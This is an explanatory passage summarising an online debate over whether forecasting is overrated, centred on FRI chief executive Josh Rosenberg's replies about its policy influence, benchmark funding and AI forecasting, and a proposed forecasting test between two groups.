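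Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He said that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior US national security officials, but could not publish most of the details. His clearest public example is that the 2022 tournament partly inspired Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to fund better AI benchmarks. Forecasters had expected most existing benchmarks to become too easy within a few years, and progress on them wasn't a crux in disputes about AI's effects.

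Rosenberg thinks FRI should be compared with think tanks and data organisations such as Epoch AI, whose influence is also hard to measure. He argues that governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a very small share of that on finding out whose forecasts to trust. He agrees with critics that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that FRI's studies have included too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon. That shortage has made it hard to compare their views fairly with those of people who expect slower change.

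One commenter objected that showing influence isn't enough, because the influence could be harmful. Rosenberg agreed that FRI had published little evidence on this and said it mainly shared its case studies with funders. Another commenter suspected that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that this work was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That makes the suspected harm less likely, though both groups could still be wrong about those risks.

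The critic is right that organisations asking for millions should provide better public evidence, but this objection is much weaker against a short list of questions shared by two organisations. In a comment on the copy of the post on LessWrong, a discussion site, the organiser of an annual AI forecasting survey reports spending 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition. The organiser considers the survey at least slightly useful, but warns that people may read too much into forecasters' rankings when there are so few questions.

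Alder and Birch's test would cost more, because they would have to pay up to $200,000 for the agents and also pay for 120 reviews. Following the critic's advice to start with a problem, both groups should name a decision that depends on the test before they agree to it. If neither can, they should choose a cheaper question. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and points out that it can keep producing the conditional forecasts needed to find cruxes, a task that bores people. AI could suggest hundreds of questions, but Alder and Birch would still have to say which answers would change their minds.
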